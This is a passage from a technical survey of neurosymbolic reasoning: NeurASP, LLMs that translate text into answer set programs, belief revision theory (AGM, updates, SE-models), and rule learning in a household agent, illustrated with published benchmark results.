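| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

An answer's probability is the total probability of the answer sets that contain it, so the sum is 8 with probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. An agent that kept only the most likely reading of each image would also answer 8, but it would have no record that the answer had a 44% chance of being wrong.

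When the rules allow several answer sets for the same reading, NeurASP divides the reading's probability equally among them, which can make a gap in the rules look like evidence. Suppose the household agent has to find a book from a picture of its cover, and a network gives 0.9 for a cookbook and 0.1 for a novel. The faulty rules allow a cookbook to be in either the library or the kitchen, so each room gets 0.45 from the cookbook reading. The library also gets 0.1 from the novel reading, for a total of 0.55, so the agent would look there even though the book is very likely a cookbook. Once the designer adds the exception that puts cookbooks in the kitchen, the kitchen gets 0.9. A reviewer who saw only the 0.55 might blame the network for a fault in the rules.

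NeurASP programs can include defaults. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a network labels the people and cars in a photograph, and under a default rule, people are smaller than cars. An exception applies when a car is closer to the camera than a person but takes up less of the picture. The car must then be smaller than the person, and another rule classifies it as a toy. Cars that look small because they are far away remain ordinary cars. The network has no label for toy cars, so this classification comes from rules that a person can read.

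Rules can also correct a network's mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to read Sudoku boards from images. After training on 15 boards, it read 15% of the test boards without an error. Adding the rules against repeated digits raised this to 49%, and also requiring the board to have a solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training boards, the network alone made no mistakes. To solve a Sudoku variant with an extra restriction, the researchers added one rule and kept the same network.

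### Training a network through the rules

In the examples so far, the network's probabilities pass to the rules. During training, information can also pass from the rules to the network. Suppose the correct sum of the two digits is 8, but nobody has labelled the digits. Moving 0.1 of the first image's probability from 5 to 3 would raise the probability of 8 from 0.56 to 0.62. Moving 0.1 of the second image's probability from 3 to 5 would raise it from 0.56 to 0.58. NeurASP calculates which changes would make the correct sum more probable and adjusts the network accordingly, so the network can learn to read digits when given only the sums as labels. The network can also learn wrong readings that happen to give the right sums.

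Yang and colleagues used the same method to train a network to solve Sudoku puzzles given as text. Training with the rules raised the share of boards it solved from 29.1% to 66.5%. They used the rules only during training, so the finished network solves puzzles without them. A reviewer can read the rules used in training but cannot trace any particular answer back to them.

Adding a correct rule can make training worse. In a task of finding the shortest path through a small grid, training with three kinds of rule raised accuracy from 22.4% to 40.1%. Adding a fourth, which prohibited paths along missing edges, lowered it to 22.7%, a drop that a reviewer could not have predicted from reading the rule. Yang and colleagues explain that the missing edges varied between examples, which made it hard for the network to learn a general pattern.

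NeurASP also scales poorly because it lists the answer sets one by one, and each additional digit multiplies their number by ten. Rader and Russo find similar limits across the field: simple test images, a lot of hand-written knowledge, and programs that run out of time. They add that hundreds of thousands of answer sets may spread the training signal across so many possible explanations that the network learns little from it.

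### Trying the rules first

*Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning Guiding Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (Riley and Sridharan, 2019) describes an earlier system that uses a learned classifier only when its rules give no answer. The system answers questions about images, such as why a stack of blocks is unstable or what a traffic sign means. Separate neural networks extract features chosen by the designers, such as a sign's shape, colours and main symbol. These features enter the rule program as facts, without probabilities. For example, one rule classifies a blank, blue, circular sign with a cross through it as a no-parking sign.

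If the rules classify the image, they also provide the answer to a "why" question. Otherwise, a decision tree classifies it and another neural network chooses the explanation. In one published run, the rules could not classify a triangular sign with a bumpy-road symbol. The decision tree classified it by its colours alone, and the network then gave the correct meaning, "uneven surfaces ahead". Colours are not normally enough to identify a traffic sign, but this tree was trained only on signs that the rules could not classify.

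A reviewer therefore needs to know how this system reached each answer. An explanation from the rules uses the same facts as the decision, but one from the final network is another prediction and may sound just as sensible when it is wrong.

Riley and Sridharan compared their hybrid system with one that used only neural networks. On traffic signs, the hybrid was more accurate when there were few training images and at least as accurate when there were more. On stacks of blocks, the network-only system was at least as accurate as the hybrid. Tiny differences in position could decide whether a stack fell. The hybrid's features, such as the number of blocks and whether the stack leaned, did not record these differences, so no rule could recover them.

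The hybrid gave better explanations in both tests, but Riley judged an explanation by whether it mentioned every relevant feature, which favours a system designed to list features.

### An LLM translates language into facts

When the input is text, an LLM can translate it into facts. A person decides which kinds of fact are allowed and writes the rules that use them. The LLM's translation is the opaque part, but anyone can compare the facts with the original text.

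Several systems of this kind reason with s(CASP), a goal-directed form of ASP. A conventional ASP solver computes whole answer sets. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that s(CASP) instead starts with a question and works backwards. To find out whether Tweety flies, it takes the flying rule and looks for proof that Tweety is a bird. It then checks that Tweety is not abnormal by showing that nothing makes Tweety a penguin. The result contains only the part of an answer set needed for the question, and the steps form a justification.

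*VECSR* (Tudor, Arias and Gupta, 2025) used s(CASP) without an LLM to plan household tasks in VirtualHome, the simulator that KAT uses, and took the facts directly from the simulator. The home produced nearly 3,000 lines of facts, and half of the ten test tasks took more than ten minutes to plan. Removing irrelevant rooms, rules and objects from the program before each task cut the average planning time to 2.7 seconds, although changing the bed sheets still took 14. Working backwards from a goal, as s(CASP) does, was not enough to make planning fast. As with KAT, a reviewer has to check what the agent left out.

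The researchers had written rules for only those ten tasks, but the agent also completed 39 of 55 new ones. Six of the 16 failures happened because nobody had written a rule for opening things. The researchers could identify that gap and write the missing rules.

They also report that VECSR's plans are 100% correct, which is true by definition because they describe each task as a final state and the agent accepts only plans that reach it. If the description left out something the person wanted, a plan could ignore it and still count as correct. For comparison, 12 people judged GPT-4o's plans to be correct 66% of the time. An earlier study found that people accepted only 70% of human-written plans, so GPT-4o's score may partly reflect how strict the judges were.

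Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, added the translation step. One of their tests uses questions such as why a toy car rolls further on a wooden floor than on a thick carpet. GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, translates the observation and the two possible answers into facts like these:

```
observed(distance, higher, floor)
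answer_a(friction, higher, carpet)
answer_b(friction, higher, floor)
```

Hand-written rules specify which of 19 properties, including friction, speed and heat, rise or fall together. Under these rules, the greater distance on the floor implies that the carpet has more friction, so the first answer is right.

The rules helped a small version of GPT-3 but not a much larger one. The small version answered 63.5% of the test questions correctly alone and 85.2% when it only translated and the rules did the reasoning. The larger version scored 90.5% both ways. On a separate set of development questions, the larger version scored slightly higher alone (93.1%) than with the rules (90.6%). The rules made up for weak reasoning but could not correct a bad translation. For example, when a question mentioned smoke, the LLM sometimes gave "smoke" as the property instead of "heat", and no rule covered smoke.

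A wrong fact can also appear alongside a correct answer. In one of their arithmetic problems, Joan starts with 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. The published justification correctly concludes that she gave away 43, but it lists the 27 remaining shells as Sam's. A reader who checked only the subtraction would miss this mistake. It may be a printing error, because the list of facts printed for the same problem correctly assigns those shells to Joan.

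Rajasekharan and colleagues also built a bot that recommends restaurants. GPT-3 translates each message into facts such as cuisine, price and rating, and the rules determine what information is still missing. If the user wants curry, for example, a rule adds Indian and Thai food to the search. The translations were 89.33% accurate in a test on 500 restaurant descriptions. The bot finds restaurants in a database, which prevents a mistake GPT-3 made when it ran the conversation alone. A user asked for an expensive restaurant, and GPT-3 recommended a cheap one and described its prices as moderate.

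GPT-3 also turns the bot's conclusions back into English, and the database does not prevent the mistakes it can make in that step. The list of allowed facts also limits what the bot can handle. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (2025) describes a bot of this kind, AutoConcierge, that accepts extra requirements only if the designer has already defined them. If the designer had not thought of quiet restaurants, for example, the rules could not use a request for one.

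### An LLM writes the rules

Writing rules by hand takes time and skill, so researchers have begun to leave that to LLMs as well. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, use a loop with three steps:

1. The LLM reads a problem in ordinary language and writes an ASP program for it.
2. A solver runs the program and returns an answer set or an error message.
3. The LLM compares the result with the problem and either accepts it or rewrites the program and tries again, up to ten times.

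The people who run the system provide general instructions and a short guide to ASP, but no rules or examples for the particular task. The LLM sends a complete program to the solver, which sends back the results. Anyone who knows ASP can read the program, but they can't see how the LLM interpreted the text.

Ishay and Lee tested five LLMs from 2025. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent.

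| Benchmark | LLM alone | LLM with ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Large logic grid puzzles | 65.3 | 88.5 |
| Grid puzzles of up to 12 × 12 | 24.2 | 71.3 |
| Unusual Sudoku puzzles | 8.4 | 59.8 |
| Planning with disguised blocks | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Default reasoning, skeptical | 59.0 | 90.5 |
| Default reasoning, credulous | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Average | 51.3 | 78.0 |

The default reasoning problems come from the MultiLogicNMR benchmark and cover skeptical conclusions (true in every answer set) and credulous ones (true in at least one). A solver can check all the answer sets, while an LLM working alone has to keep track of the possibilities.

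BoardgameQA also contains conflicting rules, but each problem states which rule takes priority. Ishay and Lee suggest that LLMs can learn a routine for resolving such conflicts, and that some of the questions may have been in their training data. The average score fell slightly only because one model, DeepSeek V3, dropped from 71.3% to 44.0%. The average for the other four models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, rose from 88% to 92%.

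Most of the improvement came from revision. Without it, the LLMs' programs gave the right answer 54.6% of the time, little better than the 51.3% for LLMs alone. The guide to ASP also helped, especially when it was short. More documentation reduced errors in the code but made the programs less complete. On the grid puzzles of up to 12 × 12, the four reasoning models left out 46 constraints in total without a guide, 66 with a long guide and 32 with a short one.

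Current models would probably score higher, and may solve many of the puzzles without a solver. These scores are still useful evidence of where the loop fails, because the solver's feedback contains no independent information about what the original text meant.

### Defaults in a monotonic solver

Ishay and Lee also replaced ASP with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether logical and mathematical conditions can all be true together. SMT's logic is monotonic, like classical logic. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the LLMs no guide to either language.

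SMT did better than ASP on the grid puzzles and the planning problems, and about as well on Sudoku. Ishay and Lee think the LLMs had probably seen more SMT code during training. On default reasoning, however, SMT scored 35.8% on skeptical questions and 35.0% on credulous ones, against 92.9% and 84.3% for ASP. Guessing would give 33.3%. On BoardgameQA, SMT averaged 60.1% and ASP 82.1%.

The SMT programs returned "unknown" for 94.5% of the skeptical questions. A default rule applies unless there is an exception, but SMT cannot assume that an exception is absent just because nothing implies it. A programmer can work around this by specifying when each exception is false, so the result does not rule out using SMT for such problems. One LLM, o4-mini, reached 80% on BoardgameQA with SMT. But the workaround requires the long lists of conditions that default rules were meant to avoid, which gives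 both the LLM and a human reviewer more to check.

### Why an LLM's approval is weak evidence

An ASP solver can find errors in the code but cannot check whether the program matches the text it came from. In one of Ishay and Lee's examples, an LLM wrote a program to work out who lived in each of six houses and what type of house each person had. The first program ran, but its solution made house 3 a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin, because the program gave each type of house exactly one location without limiting each location to one type.

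That mistake is easy to spot in the output, but others are not. Suppose a clue puts the lawyer somewhere to the right of the actor, and the LLM writes a rule that puts the lawyer immediately to the right. The solution may still look valid, with one person in each house. If the LLM checks it with the same misreading of the clue, it will find that the solution fits and miss the error.

The errors left after revision fit this explanation. On the grid puzzles and Sudoku, 360 of the four reasoning models' first programs would not run because of errors in the code, but only 18 of the final programs had such errors. The number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, partly because fixing the code exposed mistakes in meaning. Another 104 had no answer set.

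The LLM had instructions to accept a result only if it was certain. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 50 of the 989 cases it accepted, or 5%, and DeepSeek V3 was wrong in 249 of 667, or 37%. Revision could also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On credulous questions, DeepSeek V3's score fell from 71.0% with its first programs to 55.3% after revision.

These figures may understate the number of bad programs, because Ishay and Lee checked the final answers. A program with a wrong rule can still answer a question correctly, especially when there are only three possible answers. The wrong rule would matter more if someone reused the program on new cases.

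A better check would use information independent of the LLM's reading of the text. A person could compare each rule with the original sentence, or write test cases with known answers before seeing the program. A different LLM might catch some mistakes, but it could also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

### Writing the rules once and reusing them

This kind of review is more practical when one program applies to many cases. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate written policies into ASP. For each question, a smaller LLM extracts the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver applies the rules. LLMs produce both the facts and the rules, but a person can review the rules before anyone uses them.

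For airline baggage fees, the best of the four smaller LLMs gave the right total 38% of the time when it answered directly from the policy. When it only extracted facts for the solver, the system was right every time on the original questions and 98% of the time on reworded ones. The weakest LLM improved from 1% to 61%. The researchers did not test how well Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model that wrote the rules, answers directly, so some of the improvement may come from that model rather than the solver.

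The baggage rules also show how a program can settle a question that the policy leaves open. In 94 of 300 cases, the program had more than one answer set because the policy did not make clear which bag should travel free. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest result. This seems reasonable, but a reviewer who looked only at the policy would not find that instruction.

On income tax, the system was right only 31% of the time with each of the four LLMs. The LLMs differed greatly in size and ability, so the identical scores suggest that the main problem was something they shared, most likely the translated rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their programs. If the rules are at fault, a better LLM for extracting facts would not help, but one correction to the program could fix the same mistake in every later case.

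The approach did not consistently improve results on workplace conduct, where the LLMs were already about 95% accurate when they answered directly. Applying a rule against working under the influence of drugs or alcohol takes almost no logical reasoning. The hard part is judging whether a description of someone's behaviour fits the rule, and the LLM does this before it passes a fact to the solver.

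## What happens to conclusions when a rule changes

Correcting a written rule affects every later case and can change conclusions that nobody meant to change. An agent's conclusions can also change while its rules stay the same. Suppose the household agent believes that a book is in the library. It might learn that the book is a cookbook. It might then look for it in the kitchen and not find it. Or the family might move all the books to the office. The agent has to give up a belief each time, but only the move to the office requires a new rule.

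### A new fact under the same rules

The household program can already handle the news that a book is a cookbook. These are the rules involved:

```
in(B, library) if book(B), not ab(B), not -in(B, library).
in(B, kitchen) if cookbook(B), not -in(B, kitchen).
ab(B)          if cookbook(B).
```

When the agent learns that book c is a cookbook, it stops concluding that c is in the library and concludes that c is in the kitchen. If that turns out to be wrong and the agent deletes cookbook(c), it again concludes that c is in the library.

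A reviewer who compares the rule files from before and after will find no difference. To explain the change, the reviewer needs a record of the facts the agent had at each moment.

### An exception that nobody listed

Now the agent goes to the kitchen, and the cookbook is not there. If the agent had known this from the start, the condition "not -in(B, kitchen)" would have failed, and the kitchen default would not have applied. But the agent assumed at step 0 that the book was in the kitchen and did not look until step 1.

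*REBA* (2015), which describes a robot architecture that KAT builds on, treats only the robot's observations at step 0 as facts. It uses later observations in a test, called a reality check, that eliminates any answer set whose predictions differ from them. If a later observation could overrule a prediction, the inertia rule would not apply, and the program would conclude that the book had left the kitchen by itself.

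The missing cookbook fails this test. The default puts it in the kitchen at step 0, and inertia keeps it there at step 1 because no action has moved it. The reality check then eliminates the only answer set, so the agent has no conclusions about anything.

A consistency-restoring rule prevents this. In the version below, "if_needed" marks such a rule. The equivalent in SPARC, the system KAT uses to solve its programs, is ":+". The term d(B) names the kitchen default as applied to book B.

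```
holds(in(B, kitchen), 0) if cookbook(B), not ab(d(B)).
ab(d(B))                 if_needed cookbook(B).
```

The second line allows the agent to assume that a cookbook is an exception, but only as a last resort. With an ordinary "if", every cookbook would be an exception and the default would never apply. *SPARC* (Balai, Gelfond and Zhang, 2013) defines the procedure. The solver first looks for an answer set without using any consistency-restoring rules. If there is none, it turns on the smallest number of these rules that will produce one. The missing cookbook needs only one such rule, so the agent assumes ab(d(c)) and the default no longer applies to that book.

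The agent still has to decide where to look next. In *REBA*'s example of ranked defaults, a textbook is usually in the main library, otherwise in the auxiliary library, and otherwise in the office. The only other room is the kitchen.

| What the robot observes | Where it believes the textbook is |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Main library |
| Not in the main library at step 0 | Auxiliary library |
| Not in either library at step 0 | Office |
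| Not in the main library at step 1 | Auxiliary library, at both steps |
| Not in the libraries or the office at step 1 | Kitchen |

When the robot finds at step 1 that the book is not in the main library, it also corrects its belief about step 0. If there were a fifth room, the observations in the last row would leave two answer sets, one for each remaining room.

Choosing the explanation with the fewest exceptions is crude, because it favors one far-fetched exception over two ordinary ones. It can also leave a tie. When a book is missing from its usual place, Dodampegama and Sridharan's agent can conclude either that the book was never there or that somebody moved it. These explanations tie if each requires one assumption.

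A planner could also misuse these rules. Suppose the agent has to get the cookbook within five steps, and the kitchen is too far away. The program then has no answer set unless the solver assumes that the book is somewhere closer. *REBA* guards against this by first counting the exceptions needed to explain the observations, then forbidding the planner to assume more. But if several explanations of the same size remain, the robot accepts a plan as long as it works under one of them. A reviewer should therefore check the ab atoms in the answer set, which name every default that the agent set aside.

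### When the default itself is wrong

When a cookbook is missing from the kitchen, the agent keeps its default rule that cookbooks are in the kitchen, so it will still expect to find the next one there. That is reasonable after one surprise. But if the family has moved 40 cookbooks to the office, the agent will have to assume 40 exceptions, most of them after a wasted trip. At that point, either a designer or an agent that can learn rules from experience needs to replace the default.

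If the designer only adds a new default for the office, the old one still applies, and each novel would be in the office in one answer set and in the library in another. So the designer changes "library" to "office" in the first rule. This works for novels, but the conclusions about cookbooks depend on what the designer does with the other two rules.

| Further edit | Where the agent expects a cookbook |
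|---|---|
| None | Kitchen |
| Delete the kitchen default | Nowhere in particular |
| Delete the exception for cookbooks | Office in one answer set, kitchen in another |
| Delete both | Office |

The logic does not determine which old beliefs to keep. If the family moved the cookbooks too, only the last edit is right. But "all the books are in the office now" might have meant only the books that used to be in the library, in which case the designer should leave both rules alone.

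### The AGM theory of belief change

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of this problem in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. It describes an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from them in classical logic. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations:

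- Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing, even if the result is a contradiction.
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, gives up p without adding the claim that p is false.
- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two. In the notation of *ZX-Calculus* (2026), with ¬p for "p is false", it is:

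K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept a new claim p, the agent first stops believing that p is false and then adds p. Suppose it believes that every book is in the library, that the atlas is a book, and that nothing is in two rooms at once. It then learns that the atlas is in the office. Before adding this, it has to give up at least one of the three old beliefs, and giving up any one of them is enough.

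AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that a rational revision has to meet. In words, they are:

1. The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.
2. It believes the new information.
3. It believes nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new information together.
4. If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, it keeps all of them.
5. Its beliefs are consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
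6. Wording makes no difference, so two equivalent sentences lead to the same beliefs.
7. Revising by "p and q" gives no beliefs beyond those from revising by p and then adding q.
8. If q is compatible with the beliefs after revising by p, revising by "p and q" keeps everything that revising by p and then adding q would give.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that these are standards of rationality, so people who break them in practice are irrational under the theory and are not evidence against it.

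The postulates do not determine which belief about the atlas to give up. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) restates the theorem that an agent satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it revises as if it had ranked every possible state of the world by plausibility and, on learning p, moved to the most plausible states in which p is true. The postulates do not fix this ranking, so two agents with different rankings can both satisfy them and still give up different beliefs. Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on where the ranking should come from. In a rule program it comes from the designer, who decides which rules to delete.

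### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished two reasons for changing a belief. Revision corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, while update changes beliefs because the world has changed.

Suppose the agent knows that either the atlas or the cookbook is on the table, but not both. It then learns that the cookbook is on the table. If the cookbook was there all along, the atlas is not on the table. If somebody has just put the cookbook there, the atlas may be on the table too.

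Slota and Leite (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models*, explain that an update changes each state the agent considers possible only as much as the new information requires. If only the cookbook was on the table, nothing changes, but if only the atlas was there, both are there now. The agent therefore no longer believes that only one of them is there, even though the new information was compatible with that belief. AGM's fourth postulate forbids this, which is why Katsuno and Mendelzon wrote separate postulates for updates.

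The new default that the books are in the office would be the same whether the family moved them there on Monday or had always kept them there. If the family moved them on Monday, the agent's trip to the library the Friday before was sensible and the justification in its log was sound. If the books were always in the office, that justification used a false rule. A reviewer can tell which happened only if the designer recorded the date from which the new rule applies.

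### What each belief rests on

AGM describes what an agent believes without recording why. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, records the justifications for each belief. If the agent believes the cookbook is in the kitchen because of a default rule and a camera report, it can keep the belief when the rule is withdrawn, but it must drop the belief if the rule was its only reason.

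An ASP solver gets the same result without keeping these records. It recomputes the answer sets from the remaining rules, so a conclusion survives if any support for it survives. LLMs have more trouble. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open LLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a simple task, which is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score, so the answer should still be B when the researchers withdraw B's priority and ask again.

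All the LLMs chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They tended to drop the answer along with the reason for it. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. In a further test on five of the LLMs, an instruction to review the remaining evidence helped by less than nine percentage points. Larger current models would probably do better, but an LLM's task is harder than a solver's in one respect, because the withdrawn premise stays in the conversation and the LLM has to ignore it, whereas a solver deletes it.

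### Programs that agree today and differ after an edit

Slota and Leite report that AGM's postulates, and Katsuno and Mendelzon's, proved unsuitable when researchers applied them to answer sets. The cookbook example shows one reason. The news that the book is a cookbook contradicts nothing the agent believed, so the fourth postulate would require the agent to keep believing that the book is in the library, even though default rules exist to let the agent drop such a belief.

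The sixth postulate causes a less obvious problem. If wording makes no difference, two programs with the same conclusions should respond to new information in the same way. These two do not:

```
Program 1:  in(novel, library).
Program 2:  in(novel, library) if not on_loan(novel).
```

Programs 1 and 2 each have one answer set, in which the novel is in the library. If the designer adds the fact `on_loan(novel)` to each, program 1 still implies that the novel is in the library, but program 2 no longer does. Comparing only their conclusions before the edit would not have revealed this difference.

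Two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same answer sets whatever rules someone adds to both. A reviewer can check this without trying every possible addition by comparing the programs' SE-models (short for "strong equivalence"). An SE-model is a pair of sets of atoms, I and J, with I contained in J. J satisfies every rule in the program, and I satisfies every rule in the reduct for J, the simplified program used to test whether J is an answer set. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same SE-models. With only the atoms in(novel, library) and on_loan(novel), program 1 has three SE-models and program 2 has seven. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (2017) lists nine programs with two atoms that share the same single answer set, but no two of them have the same SE-models.

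Adding rules can remove SE-models but never create new ones, so they behave monotonically even though answer sets do not. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) uses this to bring AGM back, by treating a program's SE-models as the proposition that it expresses. Slota and Leite tried the same approach for updates and found a serious flaw. Their example, with household names in place of letters, compares these programs:

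```
Program 3:  light_on.                  fridge_open.
Program 4:  light_on if fridge_open.   fridge_open.
```

Programs 3 and 4 are strongly equivalent, since the fridge is open and the light is on in both, whatever anyone adds. If somebody then closes the fridge, the light should stay on in program 3, where it is a separate fact, but go off in program 4, where nothing supports it any more. An update method that uses only SE-models and follows Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates must give both programs the same result, so it gets one of them wrong. Strong equivalence covers additions, but the result of removing or overriding something also depends on how the designer wrote the rules. Doyle's records contain this information, which SE-models lack.

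Other methods work on the rules as written. *A Program-Level Approach to Revising Logic Programs under the Answer Set Semantics* (Delgrande, 2010) gives the new rules priority as a group. Its method finds their answer sets first, then carries the results over to the old program. It always keeps the new information and satisfies a core group of AGM's postulates. But methods that depend on wording can behave oddly. Slota and Leite note that under most rule-update methods, adding an empty statement such as "a if a" can change the result.

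### What to compare before and after an edit

An edit can affect conclusions about subjects that it never mentions. Suppose the agent keeps the library unlocked while a wanted book is there, and keeps the heating on while the library is unlocked. If a designer adds the rule that oversized books are exceptions to the library default, the agent may turn off the heating. A reviewer can follow that chain by reading the rules. Balai and colleagues give a stranger example, which looks like this in household terms:

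```
checked(kitchen).
unfinished  if not checked(R).
-unfinished if not unfinished.
```

The kitchen is the only object named in the program, so the agent concludes its search is finished. Then someone adds the fact humid(cellar). The cellar is now a possible value of R, and nobody has checked it, so the agent concludes the search is unfinished. Most solvers reject the second rule because R appears only after "not". SPARC requires designers to declare which kinds of object each predicate applies to, which also lets it catch misspelled names.

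To review an edit, an auditor can run the old and new programs on the same set of saved situations. These should include situations that are not true at the moment, such as a book on loan or a broken camera, because programs that agree today may differ there. For each situation, the auditor should compare:

- how many answer sets there are, since an edit can leave none or create a second one;
- which conclusions are true in every answer set, and which in only some;
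- the justification for each important conclusion, even if the conclusion is the same;
- which defaults the agent set aside to restore consistency;
- the plan that the agent chose.

The auditor also needs to read the changed rules, because of cases like the fridge light. If the designer meant only to reword the rules, comparing SE-models is a stronger test than checking any number of saved situations, at least for later additions.

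### Learned models that lag behind the rules

Even a correct edit to a rule leaves a hybrid agent's learned models unchanged. A designer can replace the library default in a minute, but KAT's decision trees still reflect the human's old habits. If the human always walked to the library shelf before picking up a book, a tree may have learned to predict a pickup only there. When the books move to the office and the human walks there to get one, the tree predicts that they will not pick it up, so KAT goes to fetch the same book itself.

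KAT revises its trees after repeated mistakes, which works well for a teammate whose habits drift. But after a rule change, the agent has to make several mistakes before it revises the trees, and this could take weeks if the human picks up a book only once a week.

An outdated forecast could override the new rule in a home where the agent cannot see every object. Suppose the human is in the library, and a tree predicts that they are about to pick up a novel. Under the new default the novel is in the office, and an executability condition prevents people from picking up objects in another room. The program treats the forecast as a fact, which contradicts these rules, so it has no answer set. The solver can restore one by assuming that this novel is an exception to the new default and is still in the library. KAT's experiments avoid this because the simulator reports where everything is.

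Retraining every tree after every edit would also be a mistake. The trees predict what a person does, and a person may keep walking to the library out of habit for a few days after the move. During those days the old tree predicts better than a retrained one.

Outdated information can harm an LLM agent even when the agent also has the correct information. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o cross a frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares, some of them deadly holes. The agent received an up-to-date map at every step. It also received a written memory of which squares were safe, but the researchers had since changed about 14% of the squares. The agent died in 74.4% of runs with the memory, compared with 28.0% without it. When it first checked the memory against the map and removed the entries it judged outdated, the death rate fell to 31.6%. A current model may rely more on the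 map.

Outdated information is harder to identify in everyday conversation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs notice when a new remark makes an old one obsolete. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. Models often recognised a change when asked about it directly but did not act on it. When the old and new remarks concerned the same subject, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the changes but took only 39% into account in its advice. Nearly every model did worse when the new remark affected the old one indirectly, as a broken leg affects cycling.

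A rule program would drop the cycling plan immediately if someone had written a rule connecting broken legs with cycling. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that uses an LLM to make such connections and mark old entries as outdated when new information arrives. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on the requests for advice, the model still scored only 32% when the remarks concerned the same subject and 43% when the consequence was indirect.

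*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) gives one reason such failures are hard to catch. A checker that looks for outdated claims in a draft answer will miss a plan that depends on an old fact without stating it. For instance, a weekend plan for the wrong city may never mention where the user lives. Sun and He's system therefore also starts from each changed fact and checks whether the draft fits the new value. It scored 73.6% on the same benchmark, compared with 68.6% for their previous version.

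The same approach would suit a hybrid agent. After moving the books, the designer could list the trees that use the human's position and run them on a few invented cases with books in the office. Any tree that failed could stay switched off until the agent had recorded enough new examples. Waiting would slow the agent only a little, since KAT was only slightly slower without any forecasts of the human's actions.

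## Learning new rules and exceptions from experience

KAT can add causal laws and executability conditions to its own program. It learns them from actions with unexpected outcomes and from remarks people make. Both methods produce rules in the same language the designer used, so a person can read them.

### From a failed action to a rule

Suppose KAT has just learned that appliances can be switched on, but has no rule about their doors. In simulation, it tries to switch on a microwave with its door open, and the microwave stays off. Dodampegama and Sridharan treat a missing effect like this as a sign that the program lacks an executability condition, which KAT then looks for. An unexpected extra effect would suggest a missing causal law.

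1. It simulates the same action from many different starting states and records which attempts fail.
2. For each attempt, it lists the fluents that mention an object involved in the action, such as whether the microwave is open and where the agent is.
3. It replaces names with variables, so that "the microwave is open" becomes "appliance E is open".
4. It builds a decision tree, splitting the attempts at each level by the fluent that best separates failures from successes.
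5. It turns a branch into a candidate rule if at least 90% of the attempts in it had the same outcome and it contains at least 2% of all attempts.
6. It keeps a candidate if at least 90% of the examples support it and if it turns up again when KAT repeats the process on other subsets of the data.

Here is how the fourth step might go with 100 attempts (the numbers are invented).

| | Door open | Door closed |
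|---|---|---|
| Agent beside the appliance | 30 fail | 30 succeed |
| Agent elsewhere | 20 fail | 20 fail |

KAT measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, which is 0 if all the outcomes are the same and 1 if they are evenly split. The 100 attempts start at 0.88. Splitting them by the agent's location lowers the average to 0.60, and splitting them by the door lowers it to 0.49, so the door comes first. All 50 attempts with the door open failed, and that branch becomes a rule that KAT did learn in the experiments:

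```
impossible switch_on(A, E) if opened(E)
```

The other branch still contains both outcomes, so the tree splits it by location. This gives a second rule:

```
impossible switch_on(A, E) if on(E, L), not at(A, L), not opened(E)
```

The last condition is unnecessary, since nobody can switch on a distant appliance whether its door is open or closed. It is there only because the tree split by the door first. It is harmless while both rules are in the program, but if a designer later deletes the door rule because the family's oven works with its door open, the agent could plan to switch on the open oven from another room. Repeating the process on other subsets can help, because a tree that splits by location first gives the shorter rule. KAT's published version has no door condition.

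An earlier version of this method often learned axioms with unnecessary conditions. In one such axiom, putting an object down means that the robot no longer holds it, provided there is another object it isn't holding either. Mota and Sridharan (2020) tested this version in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, using a robot that stacks objects on a table. They removed five axioms from the robot's program and ran the learning procedure 20 times. Precision was 69.2% and recall 78.3% when axioms with unnecessary conditions were counted as errors, and 96% and 95.1% when they were counted as correct.

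The learned axioms were still useful. Without them, 55% of the robot's plans for real scenes were incorrect, and with them none were.

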